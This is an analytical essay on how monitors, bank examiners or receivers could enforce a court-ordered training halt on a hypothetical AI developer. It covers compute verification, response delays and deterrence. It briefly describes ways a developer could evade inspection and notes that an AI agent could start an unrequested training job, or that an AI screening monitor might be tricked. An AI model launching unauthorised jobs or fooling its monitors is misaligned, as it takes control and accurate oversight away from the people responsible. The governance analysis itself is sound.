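# Monitors and embedded supervisors as an alternative to taking over an AI developer

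## Monitors, bank examiners, receivers and what halting an AI developer means

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who checks whether a company obeys an agreement or court order and reports to the government or the court. A resident bank examiner is a government supervisor who works continuously on one large bank, often from an office inside it. Both leave the managers in charge. A receiver or conservator is a person or agency that takes legal control of the whole organisation in the managers' place. A conservator usually tries to preserve the organisation, while a receiver often winds it down. Governments have used these arrangements on failing banks and frauds, and have used monitors at companies as large as Siemens and Volkswagen.

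A government or court that wants an AI developer to stop work could take over the company, or it could leave the managers in place and station outsiders among them as monitors. Monitoring is milder, but whether it could maintain a halt depends on what the outsiders can see and what happens once they see a violation.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, sells access to a chatbot and trains new models in two data centres of its own and on rented machines. A judge has ordered it to stop training. With a monitor in place, the chief executive still runs the company, while the monitor's team reads records, interviews engineers and writes reports. If the team finds a forbidden training run, it can tell the company and the authorities but cannot cancel the run. An examiner would do much the same reading and interviewing, but for an agency that can issue orders itself. A receiver would have full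 custodial control, which means it would hold the passwords and bank accounts and would tell the engineers to shut the run down.

### How each supervisor gets in, and who pays

Monitors in the United States are mostly appointed through deals with prosecutors. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets set conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges, and the agreement stays between the parties. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* presents these deals as a third option between indicting a company and letting it go, for cases where a conviction would badly hurt innocent employees, pensioners or customers. If a company breaches a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the suspended case. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy,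 2023) explains that the company typically has to accept a statement of facts that prosecutors can later use against it, which makes a conviction very likely after a breach. But prosecution is slow, and reviving a case does not itself shut down the company's computers.

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023) contrasts it with an ordinary settlement, which the government can enforce only by suing for breach of contract. If a party breaks a consent decree, the government can go straight back to the judge and ask for a finding of contempt, which means disobeying the court. The judge can then impose fines, often for each day until the party complies, and stronger remedies if needed. That guidance concerns public bodies such as police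 forces and prisons, but companies enter consent decrees too. Judges generally want an order to be clear before they punish anyone for breaking it, so the wording of an order to halt matters.

A criminal conviction can also lead to a monitorship (the period and terms of a monitor's appointment). For environmental crimes, the Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Process* requires prosecutors to make any monitorship a condition of probation, in a plea agreement or in the court's judgment, and forbids them to put it in a side agreement.

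The company nearly always pays the monitor. *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (Ford and Hess) found that monitors have many different titles but work under the same basic structure. The company hires the monitor at its own expense, usually for 18 to 36 months, and the monitor reports to the government on the company's progress. A monitor might go easy on a paying client, and many of the rules are meant to prevent that. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a memo from the Justice Department's acting second-in-command, defines the monitor as neither an employee nor an agent of the company or the government. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets the current procedure for the department's Criminal Division. The company proposes three to five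 candidates and names its favourite; prosecutors interview them and can demand others. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. The division caps hourly rates and approves the budget, and each agreement must set out a process for replacing the monitor midway.

Under a consent decree, the two sides usually negotiate who the monitor will be, and the judge approves the choice. The monitor is then an officer of the court. For public bodies, the Department of Justice recommends an annual cap on the monitor's fees and a term of two or three years, which the judge can renew. In 2026, some AI companies agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to internal models, records or staff. Like monitors, they work inside the organization, but they are there with the company's consent.

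By contrast, a banking agency employs bank examiners, assigns them to banks and later reassigns them. Large banks fund much of this supervision through fees, but they pay the agency and have no say in which examiner they get. No equivalent agency supervises Larkfield, so a legislature would probably have to create one, or extend an existing agency's powers, before anyone could copy the arrangement.

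A court appoints the receiver of an ordinary company and approves the receiver's fees, which come out of the company's assets. Only the court can dismiss the receiver. Failed banks fall under a separate law, which has a public authority appoint the receiver, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. Receivers are also used for solvent companies. Ford and Hess describe how the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has sought court-ordered receivers since at least the 1960s, at first to keep managers from wasting or stealing assets and later to make solvent companies obey securities law. The receivers' duties to the court and the estate made it hard for them to run a business enterprisingly, and their presence scared off investors and customers. The regulator therefore also used milder substitutes, such as independent directors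 and special counsel with powers to investigate.

An overseer's title does not reliably show what powers the overseer has, so the list of powers in the order is what matters for Larkfield. Courts installed trustees in American labour unions to drive out organised crime. Ford and Hess report that some of these trustees could negotiate contracts and call strikes, while others could not even expel a corrupt member.

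### What a halt consists of

A halt here means a binding stop to specified AI development work that lasts until the authority that ordered it lifts it. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the work, since an order to "stop training" is too vague to check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on the computing power used for training would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Scher (2026) starts from the same premise in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and catalogues 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. He and most others who write on this have treaties between rival states in mind. One company under a court order is easier to check, because the court knows where it is and can demand its documents, but an inspector would have to look at many of the same things.

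The ban on new large training runs is the part of a halt that leaves the most physical evidence. It needs a definition of "large", which is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty on which Scher builds, starts monitoring at 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its drafters would have preferred a limit based on what the trained system can do, but computing power is easier to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding all the hardware too weak to support a large run, then verifying that the rest is not doing one. At Larkfield, an inspector would want an inventory of chips, the records of the software that assigns jobs to them, and readings of power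 use and network traffic.

Larkfield's chips will be busy even when it isn't training, because running a finished model for customers, known as inference, uses the same hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that monitoring might be able to tell the two apart without being too intrusive, but allows that a developer might subvert it or that nobody might trust it. The fallback is to show inspectors every workload. The last resort is to cut the power and let inspectors confirm that the chips are off, which would leave Larkfield with no product to sell.

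Halting a developer can include barring further training of its existing models. This extra training, called post-training, improves a finished model and can take far less computing power than the original run. The draft treaty sets a separate post-training limit of 10²³ operations for models that existed before the agreement. A judge could set Larkfield's limit at zero, but someone would then have to decide whether the company may retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw. Any change to a model file changes its digital fingerprint, so an inspector can record each file's fingerprint on the first day and later compare it with that of the file customers are using. This would detect changes to the product but not a copy being trained on another machine, which is one reason to test models for unexplained gains in ability, as Scher suggests.

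A halt means that no AI agents do research. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, such as writing and running experiments. Its power use looks much the same whether it is inventing a better training method or fixing a customer's website, so the inspector has to read the instructions that staff give to internal agents, the agents' output, the code and the experiment logs. No human could read it all, so Scher proposes that an AI system screen the code and report only what is relevant to compliance. He cautions that outsiders must confirm that the screening happens every time, and that the screening system must be competent and hard to trick. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any halt begins, perhaps all of it. They are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although close surveillance of them raises fewer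 legal objections.

This may well be the hardest part to police inside the company. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, which would fit in a single server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them in bigger, more visible experiments.

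Model weights are the numbers that training produces; together they are the model, and they fit in a file. Copying the file leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who finds it there has learned very little about whether the weights have also been taken elsewhere. The useful evidence is a list of every authorised copy, the record of who opened each one, the data leaving the building over the network, and the names of the people allowed to export files. Larkfield's own engineers administer most of the systems that keep those records, so an inspector would need logs that the engineers cannot edit.

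Halting a developer also means that no work moves to affiliates or rented computers. The evidence for this is outside the developer's building, in cloud invoices, payroll, contracts with subsidiaries and chip orders. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and hiring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites. It recommends some scepticism about how computing is labelled, for example when an AI company reports spending a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. A monitor whose mandate covers only Larkfield's premises can do almost none of this checking.

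### Orders to reform and orders to abstain

Most monitors oversee an order to reform. The company must end its bad practices, but the monitor works mainly on the compliance programme meant to prevent them from recurring. Reform happens gradually, through the monitor's recommendations. Under Morford's memo, the company may decline a recommendation as long as the government is told and given the reasons. Galeotti calls the arrangement a "collaborative endeavor" towards a single goal.

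A halt orders Larkfield to abstain from certain work and gives it nothing to build. Partial credit makes little sense, because finishing even one forbidden training run produces the model. Larkfield and the supervisor also don't share a goal, since Larkfield presumably wants to start again. The supervisor has to establish that no forbidden work took place on any machine the company can reach.

Morford writes that a monitor may not be necessary where a company has ceased operations in the area of its misconduct, and that if it ceases them later, the government may end the agreement early. This reasoning is sensible for a firm that has closed a foreign sales office, but it fits Larkfield badly because Larkfield still has its engineers, chips and weights and could probably resume within hours. It would apply only if Larkfield sold or dismantled that capacity.

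The two kinds of order overlap somewhat. An agreement to reform also forbids repeating the offence, and an order to halt would require some reforms, such as tamper-proof logs. Still, a good record of improving compliance programmes is only indirect evidence that monitors could keep a halt in place.

### Five tests

Companies complain first about cost, which includes the supervisor's fees, the staff time that supervision takes, and any damage to the business they may still do under the order. The income Larkfield loses because it is barred from training is a separate cost, since it would lose that income whether it had a monitor, an examiner or a receiver.

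Intrusiveness depends on how much the outsiders see and how many decisions they take away from the managers. An examiner who reads every instruction to every internal agent learns more secrets than a receiver who locks the data centre, even though the receiver takes away more decisions. Gallo and colleagues note that trade secrets are also why monitors' reports are rarely made public.

Detection is the chance that the supervisor notices a breach, which can differ for each part of the halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors narrow that gap. Scher's precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. However, an AI developer could move its work to a rented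 building over a weekend, which a plant operator cannot do with a reactor.

Speed of response is the time between a breach and its end. A monitor has to notice the breach, report it and wait for prosecutors or a judge to act, whereas a receiver can order a halt on the spot. Galeotti also allows sixty business days, roughly three months, just to select a monitor. The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between rival countries during which computing power keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one worked example, cooperation remains supportable only through month 18.9. The model describes states, so that figure can't be applied directly to a company, but if Larkfield can get more or better chips each year, a response that was fast enough in the first year could likewise be too slow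 in the third.

Compliance over time includes both the years under supervision and the period after the supervisor leaves. Prosecutors can extend a monitorship if they find more misconduct, or end it early if the company improves faster than expected. Ending supervision early is riskier when its purpose is to enforce a halt, because several years without a known violation may show only that the supervision was working.

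## What each kind of supervisor may see, order and enforce

A monitor has only the powers that a company agreed to or that a judge wrote into an order. Bank examiners and receivers get their powers from statutes, which apply whether or not the bank agrees. Those statutes don't cover AI developers, so for Larkfield they are mainly useful as models for a court order or a new law.

### Monitors

Monitors generally cannot issue subpoenas or question people under oath. If Larkfield's engineers refuse to hand over records of what its chips have run, the monitor can only complain to someone with more power. In the Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies Following Discussions with Corporate Crime Advisory Group* (2022), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco wrote that monitors should promptly alert prosecutors when a company denies them the information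 or people they need. She also wanted the monitor and the company to agree on a clear workplan, which keeps a review of bribery controls from growing beyond its scope. But Larkfield could learn from a workplan where the inspectors were going to look, so the order would have to allow unannounced inspections.

Morford wanted the monitor's duties to be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of repeat misconduct. He excluded investigating past misconduct, though he accepted that a monitor may need to understand it. Larkfield's monitor would need more freedom to examine the past, because nobody can tell that a model is newly trained without a full record of the models Larkfield trained before the order.

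Engineers could also arrange a secret training run through disappearing messages on their own phones. Monaco treated private phones and encrypted messaging as a problem for corporate investigations in general, and told prosecutors to check whether companies preserve work messages sent that way. An order to halt could require staff to discuss training only on systems that keep records.

Monitors have even less power to give orders. *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grindler 2010) offers prosecutors model wording for disputes. A company that declines a recommendation as too burdensome or expensive may propose an alternative in writing. If the monitor still disagrees, the Department of Justice hears both sides and may count the refusal against the company. This process is reasonable for a dispute over expense-approval software, but at Larkfield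 it would mean that the company could answer a recommendation to stop a training run with a written alternative and keep the run going while the monitor and the department considered it.

Prosecutors can negotiate for a stronger monitor than the weak standard terms provide. Compliance Week reported in 2008 that monitors varied widely in how much power they had and how long they stayed, and the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb had accepted an unusually strong one in 2005. A judge drafting an order for Larkfield could also set stronger terms.

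The standard rules on reporting suit a halt better. Morford advised that each agreement should list the kinds of new misconduct the monitor must report directly to the government. The monitor may decide whom to tell about anything else, but Morford favoured bypassing the company when the misconduct involves senior managers, endangers public safety or obstructs justice, or when the government could investigate covertly. A secret training run could meet all of these conditions. Larkfield's order should require the monitor to report any such run directly to the government, with a deadline set in hours.

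Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors decide whether the company has broken the terms, and judges have little to do with it. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, is based partly on answers from 12 federal judges who had handled cases with such agreements. They were generally not involved in the agreements themselves. The law lets a judge approve the delay in prosecution but does not otherwise specify the judge's role. People interviewed for the report mentioned disadvantages of giving judges a larger role, such as judges' lack of time, more often than advantages. If a halt rested on one of these agreements, no judge would therefore already be supervising it when an emergency came up.

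The agreement does give prosecutors another ground for acting against Larkfield. Arlen and Kahan explain in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that corporate criminal law normally punishes a company for weak internal policing only if someone also committed a crime such as fraud. A company under an agreement can be liable just for neglecting a duty that the agreement created. Prosecutors could therefore act against Larkfield for switching off a log without proving that any training took place while it was off.

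A consent decree or other court order gives the monitor a quicker route to a judge who can command the company. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the company's officers and employees, and any outsiders who know about it and help to break it, which could include a cloud provider. If a party fails to do a specific act that a judgment requires, the judge can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. For Larkfield, that could be a technician who switches off the machines. But judges often give a defendant many chances first. In the Rikers Island jail case, the judge held New York City in contempt in 2024, nine years after the consent decree.

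### When prosecutors appoint monitors, and when they remove them

The Justice Department's support for monitors has changed with each administration. Brian Benczkowski, head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors in *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Department of Justice, 2018) to favour a monitor only where they could show a need and a clear benefit relative to the cost. Monaco dropped that preference in 2021, and her 2022 memo rules out any presumption for or against monitors. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) kept most of the substance and procedure of Benczkowski's memo.

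Galeotti replaced those instructions in May 2025. His prosecutors must ask whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects American interests, whether another regulator already provides enough oversight, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself. Larkfield has no such regulator, so on the second question it would be a strong candidate for a monitor. Galeotti's memo covers only the Criminal Division. The Antitrust Division has had its own policy since January 2025, set out in *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025).

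The number of monitors doesn't closely follow the stated policy. Gallo and colleagues counted 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with listed companies between 2001 and 2019, and a third of them required a monitor. According to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*, the Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. So the drop came two years before Galeotti's memo, while the department still said it was committed to monitors.

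Prosecutors can also end monitorships early. Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier* reports that in 2025 the department began reviewing all existing monitorships to decide whether they were still necessary. This is a serious weakness if the monitor is there to enforce a halt. A new administration that wanted faster AI development could end Larkfield's monitorship without changing any law or persuading a judge. If a court had appointed the monitor, the government would have to ask the court, but a judge might see little reason to refuse if both sides wanted the monitor gone.

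### Bank examiners

Examiners have far better access than monitors do. Under the National Bank Act, an examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banking agencies can also subpoena documents and examine affiliates. Another provision lets a bank show its supervisor a privileged legal memo without losing the right to withhold it from others, which removes a common excuse for withholding documents. A company that shows such a memo to a private monitor runs a greater risk of losing that right, and monitorship agreements commonly let the company withhold privileged material.

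Only the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop, under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The agency serves the bank with a notice of charges, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. If the agency then issues a cease-and-desist order, the order takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it, unless the bank has consented. A bank that contests the charges therefore has at least two months, and usually much longer, before it must obey.

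Section 8 also lets the agency issue temporary orders, which take effect as soon as it serves them. The bank has ten days to ask a court to set the order aside. But the agency can issue one only if the misconduct is likely to do certain kinds of harm before the full proceedings end, such as making the bank insolvent or hurting its depositors. An unauthorised training run might well make Larkfield richer, so a legislature copying this power for AI developers would have to make the forbidden work itself sufficient grounds for a temporary order.

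Agencies can fine banks for each day of a violation, remove their officers, and ask a federal court to enforce an order. They can also threaten a bank with receivership. The grounds include wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order and hiding books or records from an examiner, so a bank's managers know they may lose control of the bank if they obstruct the examiners working on site. Larkfield's managers would face the same threat only if the judge's order or a new statute created it.

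### Receivers and conservators

When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) becomes the receiver or conservator of a bank, it succeeds by law to "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the bank, and to the powers that shareholders, directors and officers had over it. The FDIC may operate the business, collect what the bank is owed and cancel burdensome contracts. The bank can challenge the appointment in court within 30 days, but courts generally cannot stop the FDIC from using its powers in the meantime. The managers no longer have authority over the bank's computers, so an engineer who keeps following their instructions is disobeying the FDIC.

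The powers of an ordinary company's receiver come first from the appointing judge's order, so they depend on how it is worded. Under federal law, a receiver can take control of company property in several federal districts by filing copies of the complaint and the order in each one within ten days of being appointed. That would cover data centres in two American states, but controlling a rented cluster abroad would require help from a foreign court or the cloud provider. A receiver may also control whether the company's confidential communications with its lawyers are disclosed. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could waive a company's attorney-client privilege, and lower courts have applied similar reasoning to receivers.

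Legal control doesn't give a receiver technical control. Larkfield's receiver would need administrator passwords, people who understood the cluster, and a way to stop a resentful engineer from logging in remotely. The receiver's usual duty to preserve the company's value could also conflict with the halt. An illegally trained model might be the most valuable thing Larkfield owned, and Larkfield's creditors would want the receiver to sell it. The order should say that the halt takes priority over the creditors' interests.

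### From detection to shutdown

Suppose Larkfield starts an unauthorised training run. The table shows who must act to stop it, assuming that the examiner's agency has the power to issue temporary orders against AI developers and that the receiver is already in charge.

| Step | Monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement | Monitor under a consent decree | Resident examiner | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
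| Notice the run | Monitor's team | Monitor's team | Examiner | Receiver's technical staff |
| Report it | Monitor, to prosecutors | Monitor, to the government and the judge | Examiner, to the agency | Nobody |
| Decide that it is a breach | Prosecutors | Judge | Agency | Receiver |
| Order a stop | Nobody, unless prosecutors get an injunction | Judge | Agency | Receiver |
| Shut it down | Larkfield's engineers | Larkfield's engineers | Larkfield's engineers | Engineers under the receiver's command |
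| Respond to a refusal | Prosecutors revive the charges | Judge fines Larkfield or appoints someone to do it | Agency asks a court to enforce its order or seeks a receiver | Receiver dismisses the staff or asks the judge for help |

A monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement is the weakest of the four kinds of supervisor, because nobody under such an agreement can order Larkfield to stop. Prosecutors can threaten the company with a trial, and the threat may well work.

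To see how much difference the delay makes, suppose the run needs 10²⁶ operations and takes 100 days at a steady pace, or 10²⁴ operations a day. All the times below are assumptions rather than figures from real cases, and a determined lawyer could make the slower ones much longer.

| Arrangement | Days to notice | Days to report | Days to get an order | Days to shut down | Total days | Operations completed |
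|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor | 5 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 25 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Examiner whose agency can issue temporary orders | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Monitor with pre-authorised power to stop work | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Same monitor with live chip records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Custodian with live chip records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

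With an ordinary monitor, a quarter of the run is finished before it stops, compared with about 1% with a custodian, such as a receiver or conservator. Most of this gap is the time between noticing the run and stopping it, which is 20 days with the ordinary monitor and less than three hours with the custodian. The custodian also notices the run four days sooner because it has a better view of the chips, which a monitor could have too without taking over the company.

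The judge could remove most of the delay by authorising the monitor in advance to stop work under set conditions, such as when a job uses more than a certain number of chips and is not on an approved list. The monitor would have a technical means of suspending that job. Larkfield would have to leave the job suspended while asking the judge to overrule the monitor, so delay would hurt Larkfield instead of helping it.

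Larkfield would object that a monitor could suspend legitimate work by mistake. In training, this would probably do little harm, because large runs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints, and a legitimate run could resume from the last one. Mistakenly stopping the chips that serve customers would do much more harm, so the monitor should be able to suspend one job without cutting power to the building.

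Checkpoints also make a late stop less useful. If Larkfield kept a hidden copy of the checkpoint saved on day 25, it could later resume training from that point, and it could finish the whole run over four such interruptions. The monitor or custodian therefore has to secure the saved files as well as stop the chips.

Even the custodian is too slow to enforce a strict limit. At this pace, the run would pass 10²² operations, where monitoring starts under the draft treaty, in about 14 minutes, and 10²³, the treaty's limit for post-training, in under two and a half hours. A judge who wanted to enforce limits that low would have to require approval before a large job could start. The software that assigns jobs to chips could require one key from Larkfield and another from the monitor. The monitor would then have one of a receiver's powers, a veto over training, and the managers would keep the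 rest.

Existing procedures would be too slow for a run this fast. Even if a contested cease-and-desist order took only the minimum 60 days, Larkfield could complete 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Galeotti's target of 60 business days for selecting a monitor is about 84 calendar days, so a run that started when Larkfield signed the agreement would be 84% complete when the monitor arrived. He applies the same procedure to replacements, so a monitor's resignation could leave Larkfield without one for a similar period. A court would need to name an interim supervisor on the first day, and a deputy who could take over without a new selection.

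### When breaking the halt pays

Fast action limits the damage after a breach, but a supervisor may also deter Larkfield from trying. Suppose a successful secret run would be worth *g* to the company, and that if the supervisor catches it, Larkfield loses *L* and gains nothing. If *p* is the probability of detection, the company can expect to make (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* from the attempt. This is zero or less, and the attempt stops being worthwhile, when

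*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

Suppose a new model would be worth $20 billion. If Larkfield would lose $1 billion when caught, the supervisor has to detect at least 20/21 of breaches, or about 95%. If Larkfield would lose $20 billion, detecting half is enough. These amounts are also only illustrative, but they show that a weak penalty works only if detection is nearly perfect. The largest daily fines under banking law are a little over $2 million after adjustment for inflation. A hundred days of fines at that rate would total roughly $200 million, which would require about 99% detection.

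A judge can't necessarily fix this by raising the fine, because a company can't lose more than it has. Arlen and Kahan list this limit as one of the circumstances in which ordinary corporate liability fails. A long halt could make the problem worse, because Larkfield's value might fall to $1 billion while its rivals' models improved, leaving it with less to lose and more to gain from a secret run.

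The condition assumes that a detected company keeps nothing, which is optimistic. Its engineers may remember what they learned, or someone may have hidden a copy of the weights. If Larkfield keeps a share *k* of the gain after the supervisor catches it, the requirement becomes

*p* ≥ *g* / (*L* + (1 − *k*)*g*).

With a $20 billion gain and a $20 billion loss, the detection rate needed to deter Larkfield rises from 50% to about 67% if it can keep half of the gain after being caught. With the same gain and a $1 billion loss, the rate rises to 100% if Larkfield can keep 5% of the gain, and no amount of detection will deter it if it can keep more. Seizing the weights may therefore deter Larkfield more than another round of inspections would.

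The model also assumes that every detected breach is punished. If the authorities acted on only half of the breaches they learned about, the chance of punishment could never exceed 50%, even with perfect detection. A 50% chance of a $20 billion penalty would just about deter Larkfield, but the same chance of a $1 billion penalty would come nowhere near deterring it. A prosecutor might have good reasons to hesitate, such as not wanting to destroy a company with thousands of innocent employees, and Larkfield's managers would know this.

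Perhaps the model's largest omission is that the people who make a company's decisions have their own gains and losses. Arlen and Kahan use the term "policing agency costs" for cases where managers benefit personally from tolerating misconduct or from weak policing. A fine falls mainly on shareholders, so it may not deter an executive whose shares and reputation depend on the next AI model. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors should impose special duties on a company only when it has this problem. The duties should then either make specific people accountable or give the policing to someone without the conflict, such as an outside director or a monitor. They consider such duties inappropriate where a controlling shareholder can keep the managers in line. That exception seems risky when enforcing a halt, because the controlling shareholder may want the new AI model more than anyone.

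Existing policy has two tools aimed at individuals. Monaco encouraged companies to recover past pay from executives responsible for misconduct. Galeotti relies on a rule that company leaders must personally certify, under penalty of law, that they have an effective compliance programme when the agreement ends. That would be too late for Larkfield. If the head of computing had to certify a list of every large job each week, they would have a strong reason to refuse to run a secret one.

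Penalties don't prevent breaches that involve no calculation, such as when an engineer misreads the limit or an AI agent with access to the cluster starts a training job that nobody requested. The formula also leaves out the harm a breach does to others. If one successful breach could be catastrophic, making breaches unprofitable on average isn't enough, and the case for requiring approval in advance becomes much stronger.

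### Capture, and who should choose and pay the monitor

A supervisor needs to be close enough to a company to understand it, but this closeness can make the supervisor less objective. Supervisors who come to serve the industry they oversee are said to be captured. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Even without a bribe, an examiner who spends years among one bank's managers may come to depend on their explanations, share their view of what is reasonable, or hope for a job there.

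According to Gallo and colleagues, outside corporate monitors may be harder for management to capture, but many are former prosecutors who may not know the business well enough to improve it. Of the 42 monitors companies had hired under the agreements GAO examined, 23 had worked for the Justice Department. Some companies valued that experience, while others worried that it made the monitor too close to the prosecutors.

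Larkfield's monitor would need to recognise a disguised training run, and the people best able to do that mostly work at AI companies or recently left one. Morford allowed technical and scientific experts to serve as monitors, but Galeotti requires every candidate to certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it. This would exclude many of the engineers who know Larkfield's systems best. A former employee of a rival would be eligible, but might want Larkfield to stay halted. It may be better to appoint a monitor with no ties to the industry, who would hire engineers from several companies. No single engineer would decide whether Larkfield has complied.

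A supervisor's closeness to the company also matters less when the question is simple. Judging whether a company's culture has improved takes months of conversation with its managers, but an inspector can count chips and compare file fingerprints without talking to them much. Capture is a greater danger when the supervisor has to judge, for example, whether an AI agent was doing research or fixing a customer's website. A second team could recheck a sample of those judgments without knowing what the first team had concluded.

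The argument over who should choose the monitor became public in 2008. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008), a company had agreed to pay John Ashcroft, a former Attorney General, between $28 million and $52 million for eighteen months as its monitor. Morford apparently wrote his memo in response to the criticism. It requires a committee of prosecutors to consider candidates, so no single official can choose or veto one. GAO found that prosecutors had often drawn candidates from people they knew or colleagues had recommended, which may produce competent monitors but looks like favouritism.

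Letting the company propose candidates reduces that suspicion and probably makes cooperation easier, but it also gives the company some control over how strict its supervisor will be. Galeotti lets prosecutors deal with a stalling company by drawing up their own list if it fails to propose acceptable people. The Department of Justice's *Court Appointed Monitor Selection Process in ECS Cases* (2022), written for environmental crimes, has two methods for cases in which the court chooses the monitor. Either the defendant nominates at least three candidates and the government can veto them, or each side nominates at least two and the other can object. For a halt, the second method seems better, because Larkfield's interests are directly opposed to the government's and neither should be able to fill the list alone.

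Morford's memo did not settle how much monitors should earn, and the department left fees to the contract between the company and the monitor. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised the memo for this in *DOJ Issues Guidelines on Corporate Monitors*. Larence (2009) told Congress in *Corporate Crime* that more than half of 13 companies had concerns about the monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. Under Galeotti's 2025 budget controls, the monitor must update the cost estimate before each phase and wait for approval before starting it. Any extra payment needs written permission in advance.

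These limits protect companies from inflated bills, but they could delay an unbudgeted inspection of a rented data centre. Larkfield's monitor would need an emergency reserve that it could spend without fresh approval, and the judge could review the spending afterwards. Galeotti wants costs to be proportionate to factors including the company's profits, but an AI developer can be dangerous while making a loss. He also requires the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against overreach by the monitor.

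Someone other than the company could hold the money used to pay the monitor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors through a central fund.

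A judge could copy much of this at Larkfield. The company would deposit a year's fees with the court, which would choose the monitor, pay the bills and send a second team to repeat some of the checks. Larkfield would still bear the cost, but it could not threaten to withhold the next payment. The court would probably also have to rotate the monitor's staff, because this arrangement would do little about the more ordinary pressures of working in someone else's building every day.

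## Case histories of corporate monitors

Since 2000, courts and prosecutors have placed outside monitors in some of the world's largest companies. Most of what the monitors reported is secret, but lawsuits, regulators' findings and leaked documents partly show how they worked and what they missed. None of these companies had to halt its main business, so their histories are most useful for narrower questions, such as whether monitors got the records they asked for and who discovered misconduct that continued during the monitoring.

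| Company | Who watched it | Period | Original misconduct | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A committee of three software experts | 2003–2011 | Illegally protecting the Windows monopoly | Antitrust consent decree |
| Bristol-Myers Squibb | Frederick Lacey, a retired judge | 2005–2007 | Inflating its sales figures | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Siemens | Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister | 2009–2012 | Bribing foreign officials | Guilty plea |
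| HSBC | Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor | 2013–2017 | Letting drug cartels launder money, and breaking sanctions | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Apple | Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general | 2013–2015 | Fixing e-book prices with publishers | Injunction after a trial |
| Volkswagen | Larry Thompson, a former Deputy Attorney General | 2017–2020 | Cheating on emissions tests | Guilty plea and consent decree |

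### Siemens

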